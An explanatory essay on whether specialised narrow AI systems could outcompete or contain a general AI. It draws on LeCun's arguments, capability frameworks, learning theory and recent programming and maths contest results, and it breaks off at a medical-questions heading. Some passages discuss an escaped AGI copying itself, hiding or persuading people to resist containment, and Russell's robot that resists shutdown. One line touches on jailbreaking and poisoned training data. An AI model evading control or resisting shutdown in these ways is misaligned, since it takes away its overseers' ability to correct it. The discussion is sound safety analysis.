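# Could specialised narrow AI systems outcompete or contain a general one?

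## What is the claim, and what do "narrow" and "general" mean?

A narrow, or specialised, AI system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or recognising faces. A general system is competent at a wide range of tasks and can take on new ones. Most worries about losing control of AI concern general systems, and people occasionally propose a narrow system as the remedy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks who then directed AI research at Facebook, made the best-known proposal in a Facebook post in February 2016. He wrote that if anyone ever built a malevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI), people would only need to build a narrow AI "whose only expertise and purpose is to destroy the nasty AGI".

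Most of the post was reassurance. LeCun thought a machine takeover extremely unlikely and decades away at the earliest, and compared the engineering blunders it would take to building a car with a 1000-horsepower engine and no brakes. He then listed what engineers could already do. A $30 toy could beat its owner at chess, and programs could identify obscure plants, answer quiz questions and play Go better than most people. Nobody knew how to build an AGI. If one did appear, he argued, the narrow attacker would be much better at destroying it than it would be at defending itself, on these premises:

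1. Both machines have the same computational resources.
2. The narrow AI spends everything it has on one aim.
3. The general AI has to divide its effort, because it is also busy taking over the world.

Suppose each machine has computing power *C*, and the general one spends a share *d* of it on defence. The narrow machine then attacks with *C* and the general one defends with *dC*, which is less whenever *d* is below 1. To conclude that the narrow machine wins, LeCun needed a further premise that he left out, that a unit of computing is about as effective in attack as in defence. Let *a* be a unit's effectiveness in attack and *b* its effectiveness in defence. In this very crude model, the narrow machine wins only if *a*/*b* is greater than *d*. If the general system spends 40% of its power on defence and defence is three times as effective as attack, then *a*/*b* is about 0.33, and the narrow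 machine loses even though all three premises hold. A general system under attack could also postpone its other plans and raise *d* to 1, which would remove the narrow machine's advantage from facing an opponent with divided effort.

It may be unfair to rely on the post this heavily, because LeCun wrapped all of it in mock markup tags reading "not being really serious". Luke Muehlhauser, who formerly ran MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, responded in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016). He knew that LeCun had seriously expressed the same scepticism about those risks elsewhere, so he took the tags to cover only the duel between the two machines and answered the rest. One of his answers still bears on the duel. Muehlhauser wrote that the people LeCun was teasing feared a system that does harm incidentally while pursuing some unrelated goal, rather than a malevolent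 system. Such a system might have no conquest to distract it, and the third premise would then need a different defence.

LeCun made the argument again in 2019, in a long Facebook debate with the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, among others. The debate followed "Don't fear the Terminator", an opinion piece he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had published in Scientific American. A transcript is available as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee already has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that builders could put safeguard terms into the machine's objective and add new ones when something unforeseen went wrong, and that even a very intelligent machine would remain open to physical attack. Finally,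 people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. Given similar computing resources, he wrote, the second machine "will win every time", because "specialized machines always beat general ones".

This claim is firmer than the 2016 one and is based on a different reason. In the post, the narrow AI won because its opponent was busy with something else, which depends on the particular pair of machines. The debate version rests on a general law about what specialised machines "always" do. However, LeCun presented the idea as a backstop for the unlikely event that the other safeguards failed, and he later compared such defensive systems to a police force with jurisdiction over AI systems only. Zador had made a similar suggestion about "protector robots". Russell found it terrifying, and it left Bengio unsure that people could handle the underlying problem. LeCun also allowed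 that they were all arguing about "the sex of angels" until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous intelligent machine.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Specialized machines always beat general ones" can mean at least three things:

- The task claim: a system built for one task does that task better than a general system with the same resources.
- The conflict claim: a system built to disable a general system would succeed against it.
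- The containment claim: a narrow system could limit what a general system affects, while that system is still under its operators' control.

LeCun asserted the conflict claim and gave the task claim as his reason. His comparison with the police is somewhat closer to the containment claim, since police mostly keep order among people who are not yet out of control, but he gave no separate argument for that claim.

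The conflict claim does not follow from the task claim. A chess program can win every game against a person, but the person can still unplug the computer. In a test of skill, both sides follow rules fixed in advance. In a conflict, each side tries to compete where it is stronger, and the broader system has more areas to choose from.

LeCun could fairly answer that his machine would specialise in the conflict itself, including pulling the plug. But the AGI might copy itself to other computers, hide, pay or persuade people to help it, or attack first. A machine that could counter all of these moves would need to be competent at computer security, finding things, dealing with people and much else, so it would be a general system with a single purpose. A truly narrow machine, such as one that exploits a particular flaw in its opponent, would depend on that flaw still being there when it attacked.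 Either design might work, but a chess program's skill at chess isn't evidence for either.

The conflict claim doesn't depend on the task claim either. LeCun pointed out in the debate that a virus is infinitely less intelligent than a human being but can still kill one. The virus isn't better than its victim at any intellectual task. So even if the task claim is false and general systems are the best at every task anyone measures, a small, crude weapon might still defeat one.

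Suppose the conflict claim is true in its strongest form, and somebody owns a program that reliably wipes any computer running a given general system. Using it would be a countermeasure, an action against a system that has already escaped its operators. The program would be close to useless for supervising the same system's everyday work. The operators want to receive good code and block code with a hidden back door, and a program that can only destroy can't tell the two apart. Containment requires making that distinction for as long as the general system runs. An attack may need to succeed only once, but a single bad enough lapse can undo years of successful containment. Here too, neither ability implies the other. A locked door can contain a person but can't win a fight, and a machine with no network connection may be well contained by something that has no intelligence.

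### Narrow in what respect?

LeCun's phrase "only expertise and purpose" combines two things that need not go together. Expertise is how much a system can do, and purpose is how much it is trying to achieve. What the developers trained the system on and what the operators allow it to do are separate from both. A system may be narrow in one of these four respects and broad in another.

| System | Training | Competence | Aim | Permission |
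|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Chess | Chess | Win the game | Output moves |
| Language model tuned to screen comments | Very broad text, then examples of abusive comments | Wide | Flag abuse | Output a label |
| Paperclip maximiser, Nick Bostrom's imagined AI | Unspecified | Very wide | Make paperclips | No effective limit |
| LeCun's attacker of 2016 | Unspecified | Destroying one AGI | Destroying one AGI | Whatever the job takes |

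*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) characterises a narrow system as one that typically needs some human reprogramming or reconfiguration when its context or the specification of its task changes slightly, which gives a rough practical test for competence. A program that plays chess on a standard board but fails on a slightly larger one is narrow by this test. The paper treats generality as a matter of degree because unlimited generality is probably out of reach for any system with realistic resources.

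The comment screener in the table is a tuned general model, meaning a general model that developers have trained further for one job. This kind of model will come up most often in the rest of the discussion. When a tuned model beats an untuned one at its job, that is evidence that specialising helps. It is much weaker evidence that a system that was narrow from the start would have done as well, because the tuned model may owe much of its skill to its earlier, broad training.

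The usual map of these distinctions is a grid called the Levels of AGI, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, drew up at Google DeepMind. Its rows measure performance against people:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile.
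- Superhuman: better than every human.

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared with people who are fluent in English. The grid has only two columns, narrow and general. Narrow means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills.

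AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is in the Superhuman Narrow cell because it does that one job better than the world's top scientists. ChatGPT is in the General column, in the lowest row, as Emerging AGI. That placement dates from September 2023, and language models have improved a great deal since, so the row may be out of date, but the column still applies.

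A general system's row depends on the minimum level it reaches across most tasks, so an Emerging AGI may be Competent or even Expert at a particular task. Morris and colleagues listed the leading language models twice, once as Emerging AGI and once as Competent Narrow AI for tasks like short essays and simple coding. A general model tuned for one job also belongs in both columns. It sits under Narrow for that job, possibly in a high row, and under General in a lower row for everything it can still do. The grid therefore doesn't show whether the task claim is true, because a general system in a low row could still be better at a given task than a narrow system in a high row.

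Some critics think the grid's two columns, narrow and general, are too few. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the grid makes generality either-or and instead propose five levels, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how diverse those tasks are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column between the other two, for systems that handle a diverse and complex set of tasks across several domains. A general model tuned for programming would fit better there than in either of the original columns.

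There is no agreed way yet to measure whether a system belongs in any of these columns, so calling one "general" is partly a judgement. Morris and colleagues declined to propose a benchmark, and left open which tasks should count and what proportion of them a system must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, still finds that existing tests do not cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

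Both dimensions of the grid measure competence, so it leaves out a system's training, its aim and what it is permitted to do. Morris and colleagues cover permission with a separate scale, the Levels of Autonomy, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people choose which level to use and may keep a very capable system on a low one. The containment claim depends on that freedom, because containment would have no role if a system's abilities determined what it was allowed to do.

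### The quarrel over whether anything is general

In *EP20* (2025) of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, dated 15 December, LeCun went further and denied that general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes the exchange that followed. LeCun argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His evidence was that people are bad at chess, because good play means searching a huge tree of possible moves and human memory is too small for that. He added that robots still cannot do what any cat can.

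Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. This is the practical consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. He considers the brain general because its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it more remarkable that people had invented the game at all.

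Some of this disagreement is about words. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that human intelligence is "quite specialized" and that AGI is therefore a misnomer. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reads his objection as purely terminological. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses "general" in the way he rejects, taking humans as the only existing example of general intelligence and measuring machines against them. LeCun does not accept that the disagreement is only about words, and a paper he co-signed, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), argues the point at length. The two men did agree about large language models, which both said at Davos in January 2026 were not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

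If LeCun is right, there are no general machines for specialised ones to beat, so his 2019 sentence needs rewording. It can be read as "narrower machines always beat broader ones", and all three claims still make sense in those relative terms.

Of the three claims, the one about tasks depends most on this dispute, but the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that a finite system loses some performance by being broad. Neither estimated the size of the loss, and the theorem can't be used to estimate it, because it averages over all possible problems and nobody needs a machine that handles them all. We would have to measure whether the loss is ruinous or trivial for tasks such as protein folding or finding software flaws.

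The conflict claim depends on whether the broader system's abilities cover the things that decide a fight, such as software, networks, money and people, and hardly at all on whether humans count as "general". Human abilities cover all of those things, and a machine with the same range would be just as hard to beat if it were called specialised. The containment claim depends on what the system can reach and on whether its overseer can recognise a harmful action in time, so the label matters even less there.

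Hassabis's focus on what a system can learn does matter for both of them, though, whereas LeCun's chess example concerns what people do well. A narrow attacker or guard built around its opponent's present weaknesses is well placed only while those weaknesses last. If the opponent can learn, how long they last depends on how quickly it learns with the time, memory and data it actually has. Assuming that it is "given enough" of each doesn't help to estimate that speed.

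## Why might a specialised system do its own task better?

In 2019 LeCun stated as a general law that specialised machines beat general ones, but gave almost no argument for it. In a February 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, argued that anything with limited resources does a job better if it doesn't have to do other jobs as well. They supported this with a point about computing budgets, a comparison with ecology, a known problem in training neural networks, and the no-free-lunch theorem.

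### Limited resources and competing tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues concluded that a system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks would lose to one that concentrates on a finite set, because the energy available for each task approaches zero. This is correct, but it only rules out a machine that does everything computable. A general system in the ordinary sense handles a large but finite number of tasks, and how much worse it does on each one depends on how fast the returns to extra resources diminish.

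Suppose, for illustration, that a system's error on a task falls by 10% every time its training budget doubles. A specialist spends its whole budget on one task. A general system that divides the same budget evenly among eight tasks is three doublings behind on each, so its error is about 37% higher. Now suppose that half the general system's budget goes on training that helps with all eight tasks. Each task then gets the benefit of that half plus an eighth of the rest, about 56% of the budget, and the error is only about 9% higher. If eight groups of customers pay for the general system and its budget is eight times as large, the disadvantage disappears even if none of the training helps with more than one task. So the claim that a specialist does its own task better depends heavily on LeCun's condition of equal resources, which developers have no particular reason to meet.

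Goldfeder and colleagues see the same trade-off in ecology. They cite a review of insects and their food plants for the view that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. Natural selection then tends to favour organisms that closely fit their local conditions. The analogy with software is a bit loose, because an animal has the same body everywhere, while a program can load different parameters for different jobs. Generalists such as rats and crows also do well, and an insect that eats only one plant is at risk when that plant disappears.

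The training problem is more specific to AI. A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts a little at a time to reduce the network's error. If the network is learning two tasks at once, an adjustment that helps with one may hurt the other. The resulting loss is known as negative transfer. Take a network with a single parameter *w*, whose error is (*w* − 1)² on task A and (*w* + 1)² on task B:

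- Training on A alone gives *w* = 1 and no error on A.
- Training on B alone gives *w* = −1 and no error on B.
- Training on both gives *w* = 0 and an error of 1 on each.

A second parameter would remove the conflict, provided the network can distinguish the tasks. In this toy case, negative transfer results from a shortage of capacity. Large modern networks have billions of parameters, so negative transfer may affect them less, although conflicting adjustments could still slow their training. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning tasks together can also help when the tasks share structure. They cite a 2017 survey for the harm from negative transfer but don't estimate its size.

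Planning, or finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, is intractable in the worst case, meaning that the time it takes grows far too quickly with the size of the problem. A specialised agent can restrict the environments and goals it deals with and use their structure to avoid the worst cases. A general agent could use the same shortcuts, but it would first have to recognise which ones apply.

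### The no-free-lunch theorem

The mathematical part of the argument goes back to Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They considered algorithms that search for good values of an unknown function *f* by examining one point after another, where the possible points and the possible values are both finite in number. Let *d* be the sequence of values that an algorithm has found after examining *m* different points. Then for any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂,

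Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where both sums run over every possible function *f*. In other words, if all functions are equally likely, every sequence of results is as likely with one algorithm as with the other. Any score that depends only on the results therefore has the same average for both.

Suppose, for example, that there are three boxes, A, B and C, and each either holds a prize (1) or is empty (0), which gives eight possible arrangements. The aim is to find a prize by opening as few boxes as possible. The table gives the number of boxes opened before a prize is found, for two different search orders.

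| Arrangement (A B C) | Order A, B, C | Order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | No prize | No prize |
| 0 0 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 1 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each order finds a prize at the first box four times, at the second box twice and at the third box once, so both average 11/7 boxes when there is a prize to find. The other four orders give the same results. Choosing the second box according to what was in the first doesn't help, because opening A gives no information about the other boxes. Whatever A contains, B has a prize in half of the remaining arrangements, and so does C.

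A specialised search gains only by matching the problems that actually come up, because the theorem implies that every search has the same average across all possible problems. If only the arrangements 100, 110 and 111 ever occur, the order A, B, C finds a prize in the first box every time, while the order C, B, A needs two boxes on average. The order A, B, C does worse on 001 and 011, but this doesn't matter in practice because those arrangements never occur.

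Igel and Toussaint (2004) show in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* that all search algorithms do equally well on average over a set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that relabelling the points never produces a function outside the set. The set 100, 010 and 001 meets this condition. With exactly one prize and no hint about where it is, every order of opening the boxes takes two boxes on average to find it. The set 100, 110 and 111 fails the condition, because swapping the labels A and C turns 100 into 001, which is outside the set.

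Wolpert and Macready also counted only how many different points an algorithm examines, not its computing time. Goldfeder and colleagues present their argument about finite energy as another way of framing the theorem, but the two are independent, because the theorem would hold for a machine with unlimited energy, and a machine with little energy would have to economise even if the theorem were false.

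### Real problems are not drawn at random

Wolpert and Macready agreed that nobody in practice faces problems drawn evenly from all possible ones. But they thought that the existence of some structure in the problems people do face doesn't justify any particular algorithm. Somebody has to know what the structure is and build it into the search.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that the structure is simplicity. They measured it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A very short program can produce a million alternating 0s and 1s, but almost certainly not the results of a million coin tosses, because the chance that a random string has a program even 10 bits shorter than itself is at most 1 in 512. So if all possible data sets are equally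 likely, nearly all of them are noise, from which no method can learn anything.

With real data, by contrast, Goldblum and colleagues found that a trained network could compress the correct answers to well below the length of a plain list, both on most of the tables they tried and on two standard image collections. Neural networks also seem to be biased towards simple patterns. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences with short formulas, and even untrained language models with random parameters tended to produce simple sequences.

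In one experiment, they took a type of network designed for images and trained it on tables, including data on advertisement clicks and airline delays. Each column of the table became a pixel. The design relies on neighbouring pixels being related, as they usually are in a photograph, but in this data their arrangement had no meaning. The networks still predicted well on data they had not seen, and a mathematical bound based on the simplicity of what the networks had learned accounted for most of their accuracy. However, the experiment only tested whether an image network could learn from tables, and a method designed for tables might still have done better.

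Goldblum and colleagues also looked at whether developers need different networks for small and large collections of images. GoogLeNet, a small network, did better on the small collections, and ViT, which is larger and more flexible, did better on a large one. The researchers combined the outputs of the two, with a penalty for relying on ViT, and the combination had the strengths of both. It took more computation to run than either network alone because it contained both.

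A person may not have to pick the right method for each problem, either. Goldblum and colleagues calculated that a program could choose among 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 fresh examples. With more than 99% probability, the chosen model's error on those examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. Training 100 million models is impractical, but the number of examples needed to choose among them grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

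This reply shows that the theorem doesn't prove that every problem needs its own method. Goldblum and colleagues wrote that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of how to build models. But they were defending general learning methods, and a general method can produce a narrow system. For example, a standard network becomes a protein specialist if developers train it only on proteins. So one can accept their whole argument and still expect the best protein system to be one trained only on proteins.

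### When learning tasks together helps

To defend breadth in the trained system itself, we need some reason to think that learning about one thing improves performance on another. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues for specialised systems, but it presents such a reason before answering it. The reason is based on Stein's paradox, a result the statistician Charles Stein discovered in the 1950s.

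Suppose we have one noisy measurement of each of three or more quantities. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Stein found that a method using all the measurements together has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, give the simple version that he and Willard James published in 1961. Let there be *k* independent measurements *x*ᵢ, with *k* at least 3, each following a normal distribution around its true value with a variance of 1. Let *m*ᵢ be any initial guess at each true value. Then

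estimateᵢ = *m*ᵢ + (1 − (*k* − 2)/*S*)(*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ), where *S* = Σ(*x*ⱼ − *m*ⱼ)².

The formula usually pulls each measurement towards its guess, and pulls harder when the measurements as a group lie close to the guesses.

For example, suppose the measurements are 2, 1 and 1 and every guess is 0. Then *S* = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, the multiplier is 1 − 1/6 = 5/6, and the estimates are 1.67, 0.83 and 0.83. If the true values are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, the total squared error falls from 0.50 to 0.33. But the first measurement was exactly right, and the new estimate is off by 0.33. With other true values the total error might have risen, since the guarantee is only about the average over many repetitions.

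Efron and Morris tried the method on 18 baseball players. They took each player's batting average over his first 45 turns at bat in 1970 and pulled it towards the group average to predict his average for the rest of the season. The total squared error, on a transformed scale, fell from 17.56 with the early averages alone to 5.01, and the predictions improved for 15 of the 18 players. One exception was Roberto Clemente, who began the season at .400. The method predicted .290 and he batted .346, so his early average was slightly closer. A specialist in Clemente would have used his exceptional record from earlier years and would probably have beaten both predictions.

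The loss on a single quantity can be much worse than Clemente's. With *k* quantities, the expected squared error on one of them can rise to about *k*/4 times that of the raw measurement, or about four and a half times with 18 players. Efron and Morris reduced this danger by limiting how far the method could move any one estimate. With a mild limit, Clemente's prediction became .334 and the total error fell a little further. A general method that allows for unusual cases can therefore do better than one that treats all cases alike.

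El-Mhamdi and colleagues state the paradox too strongly by applying it to any set of separate estimates. The theorem only compares the combined method with taking each measurement at face value. If all the true values are 5, for example, no method can beat one that always answers 5 without looking at the data.

The quantities don't have to be related. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, discuss a version that adds the percentage of foreign cars in Chicago to the batting averages. But they explain that the gain is minor when the true values are far apart. For three quantities, the expected total squared error is 3 with the raw measurements. With the combined method it is at most 3 − 1/(1 + *D*), where *D* is the total squared distance between the true values and the guesses. If the guesses are perfect, the expected error falls to 2. If *D* is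 9, we can only be sure that it is at most 2.9.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that the paradox partly explains why AI models improve as they learn from more data of every kind. It can explain only a small part of the improvement if the tasks have little in common. Their other example suits pooling much better. A film recommendation service does better when it uses the preferences of similar viewers as well as a person's own history. Even there, the theorem is about the total error across all tasks. A hospital that needs one kind of scan read correctly would want the specialist if it were better at that scan, even if a general system had a lower total error across a hundred other tasks.

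### Costs that the statistics leave out

El-Mhamdi and colleagues answer the argument from Stein's paradox in two ways. Their first answer is that the argument considers only information and ignores computing resources. A method that learns from everything may need far more computing than several that each learn from a part. They compare this with science, where researchers have formed specialised communities even though any result might in principle be relevant to any other. This answer supports LeCun's claim fairly directly, because he compared machines with equal resources.

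The second answer is that the data may not be safe to learn from. If a system pools everybody's data, a malicious user can insert false examples that distort the results for everyone, as fake accounts do to recommendation systems. Pooling also makes it easier to identify a person by combining scraps of information about them.

They think general models are especially exposed to such attacks, for several reasons:

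- Developers defend against false training data mainly by removing examples that look unusual. General models learn from very mixed data, often collected from all over the web, where honest examples look unusual too.
- In a model with many parameters, an attacker has more directions in which to push the training without standing out.
- A model that accepts long inputs gives users more room for jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its safety rules.

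Two of these three reasons have more to do with size than with breadth. El-Mhamdi and colleagues count a system as general if outside users can ask it to do many tasks. By that definition, a recommendation system with trillions of parameters is specialised if it offers only one service, but it would still have the weaknesses of a large model. Similarly, a tuned general model that its operators allow only to label comments still carries whatever it picked up from the web during its earlier training.

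Their engineering argument is that specialised parts are easier to check. Engineers divide a complex program into modules with clearly defined jobs so they can test each one separately and sometimes prove it correct. Because the function SHA-256 does only one thing, turning any file into a short fingerprint, cryptographers have been able to study it for decades, and much of the world's software now relies on it. Engineers can also give each module only the access it needs, which limits the damage if an attacker takes it over. A translation model, for example, doesn't need access to the internet, the webcam or the user's files.

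This is a good reason to restrict what a system may do, but operators can restrict a general model as well. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would count a general model as specialised if it had a single job and no other access, however much it could do internally. They have shown that restricting a system's permissions is useful, but it doesn't follow that narrowing its abilities improves performance, except where somebody is trying to make the system fail.

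### The bitter lesson

The history of AI seems to count against specialisation. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods that can use increasing amounts of computing power tend to beat methods that depend on human knowledge of a subject. Cruder methods running on faster machines repeatedly overtook systems into which researchers had built their own knowledge. Goldblum and colleagues describe a similar change, from separate methods for recognising objects in images and finding topics in texts to a single design, the transformer, that handles both.

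Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson but deny that it weakens their case. They distinguish domain knowledge, which people put into a system by hand, from domain specialisation, which means focusing the system on one domain. As computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but Goldfeder and colleagues think the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

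A program that teaches itself chess from only the rules contains hardly any human knowledge of chess, yet it can do nothing else. So Sutton's lesson isn't evidence against narrow systems of that kind. It may still favour breadth indirectly. A chess program can generate as many games as it likes by playing against itself, but the developers of a system for diagnosing a rare disease may run out of patient records long before they run out of computing power. They can then use the spare power to train the system on other diseases, medical textbooks or text in general. Training a general model first and then tuning it for the task is one way to get the benefits of both breadth and specialisation.

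### Specialists inside a general model

Many large models now divide the work internally. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain multiple smaller networks, called experts, and a component called the router selects which of them process each piece of the input. If a layer has eight experts and the router selects two, the model uses only a quarter of that layer's expert parameters on that piece. Developers can therefore add many more parameters without a matching increase in the computing needed for each answer. They usually don't assign a subject to each expert. The router and the experts are trained together, and the resulting division of labour need not match fields that people would recognise, such as law or chemistry.

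Goldfeder and colleagues regard these models as an admission that sharing all the parameters among all tasks doesn't work well. They argue that such a model looks general but performs best by specialising internally. This argument has some merit, since routing is a natural remedy for negative transfer. In the single-parameter example, a router would send task A to one expert with *w* = 1 and task B to another with *w* = −1, eliminating both errors.

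Defenders of general systems can cite the same models with at least as much justification. The experts learn as parts of one network, share its other layers, and are useless alone. The user gets a single system that can do a wide range of tasks. The experts also lack most of the advantages that El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect from modules, because engineers can't easily test an expert that was never assigned a specific task.

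Goldfeder and colleagues predict that a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will not match a protein specialist at the protein task "unless it internally recovers specialization", for example by routing inputs to specialised parts. It is hard to see what result could count against this prediction, because if the combined system did match the specialist, that could be taken as proof that it had specialised internally. A fair test of whether specialised systems do their own tasks better has to classify systems by the range of work they can do for a user, and so count a mixture-of-experts model as general when that range is wide.

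## Do specialised systems still outperform general ones?

Between 2024 and late 2026, general AI models overtook specialised systems in programming contests and olympiad mathematics. They remain far behind the best chess engines, and scientists still use dedicated models to predict protein structures and the weather. In medicine and computer security, some published scores favour specialised systems and others favour general ones, partly because testers chose questions differently and gave the systems different amounts of help.

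### Programming contests

The clearest reversal came at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a tuned version of its general reasoning model o1. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how it worked:

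1. Engineers trained o1 further on hard programming problems.
2. They split each contest problem into subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each one.
3. The model also wrote test inputs, and the engineers' software grouped together programs that gave the same outputs.
4. A scoring formula, which the engineers had adjusted on earlier olympiads, ranked the groups and picked the programs to submit.

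This system scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the human field. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the hand-built selection added nearly 60 points. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without any of this machinery. It attempted each whole problem about 1,000 times, and OpenAI submitted the 50 attempts that used the most computation. They scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

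OpenAI also simulated contests from Codeforces, a programming website that rates its contestants:

| System | Method | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | General reasoning model | 1673 |
| o1-ioi | Extra training on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi | The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi | The same, with the full selection strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | Newer general model, no hand-built strategy | 2724 |

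Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, and the next general model, o3, scored another 510 points higher without that specialisation. This shows how quickly a newer general model can overtake a specialised version of an older one. It doesn't refute LeCun's claim, which was about equal resources, because o3 had also received more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful answers, and OpenAI didn't give either model's training budget.

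General models have improved a great deal since. An OpenAI system ranked sixth against 330 human contestants at the 2025 IOI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI entered a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small program around it to manage its computation, in an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals. The model solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. OpenAI has said it didn't train its systems specifically for each of these competitions.

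Tuning a general model for a specific task still helps. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes tuning NVIDIA's general model Nemotron-3-Ultra on worked solutions to programming problems before the August 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The resulting system submitted ten programs at a time and used their scores to improve its next attempts. It earned 535.4 points out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the top human contestant. The run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it, but it took place during the contest, before the problems were public.

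It is less clear that the tuned model was the best one available. On a single attempt at the 2025 problems, Ficek and colleagues measured these scores:

| Model | Tuned for contests? | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | No | 21.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Yes | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | No | 45.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | Yes, on solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | Yes, on solutions from GLM-5.2 | 59.4% |
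| GLM-5.2 | No, a general model | 66.0% |

The highest-scoring tuned model learned from a general model's solutions but scored lower than that model. However, tuning enabled the small Nano model to beat the untuned Ultra, which uses about 18 times as many parameters at each step. For a developer with a fixed computing budget, that may matter more than the highest overall score.

Much of the final score came from the repeated attempts, which also work with untuned models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had already reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems by adding a selection procedure to gpt-oss-120b, a general model. They published no score on the 2026 problems for GLM-5.2 or any other general model under the same procedure, so it is hard to say how much of the 535.4 points depended on the tuning.

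### Olympiad mathematics

Google DeepMind used two specialised systems on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AlphaProof wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer can check line by line, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language. The two systems solved four of the six problems, for a silver-medal score of 28 out of 42. They needed two to three days, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), while human contestants get nine hours.

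A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 points (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Both companies now used general reasoning models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score of 42, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved.

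Xiaohongshu calls its entry a large language model, but that label doesn't show how much olympiad mathematics the company trained it on. Some of the recent entries may be closer to tuned general models than to ordinary chatbots. However, the investor Deedy Das tried the 2026 problems on four leading models, and The Straits Times reports that all four scored 42. They included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Axiom Math, a start-up that concentrates on mathematics. If his informal test was accurate, the olympiad is no longer hard enough to distinguish general models from specialised ones.

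### Medical questions

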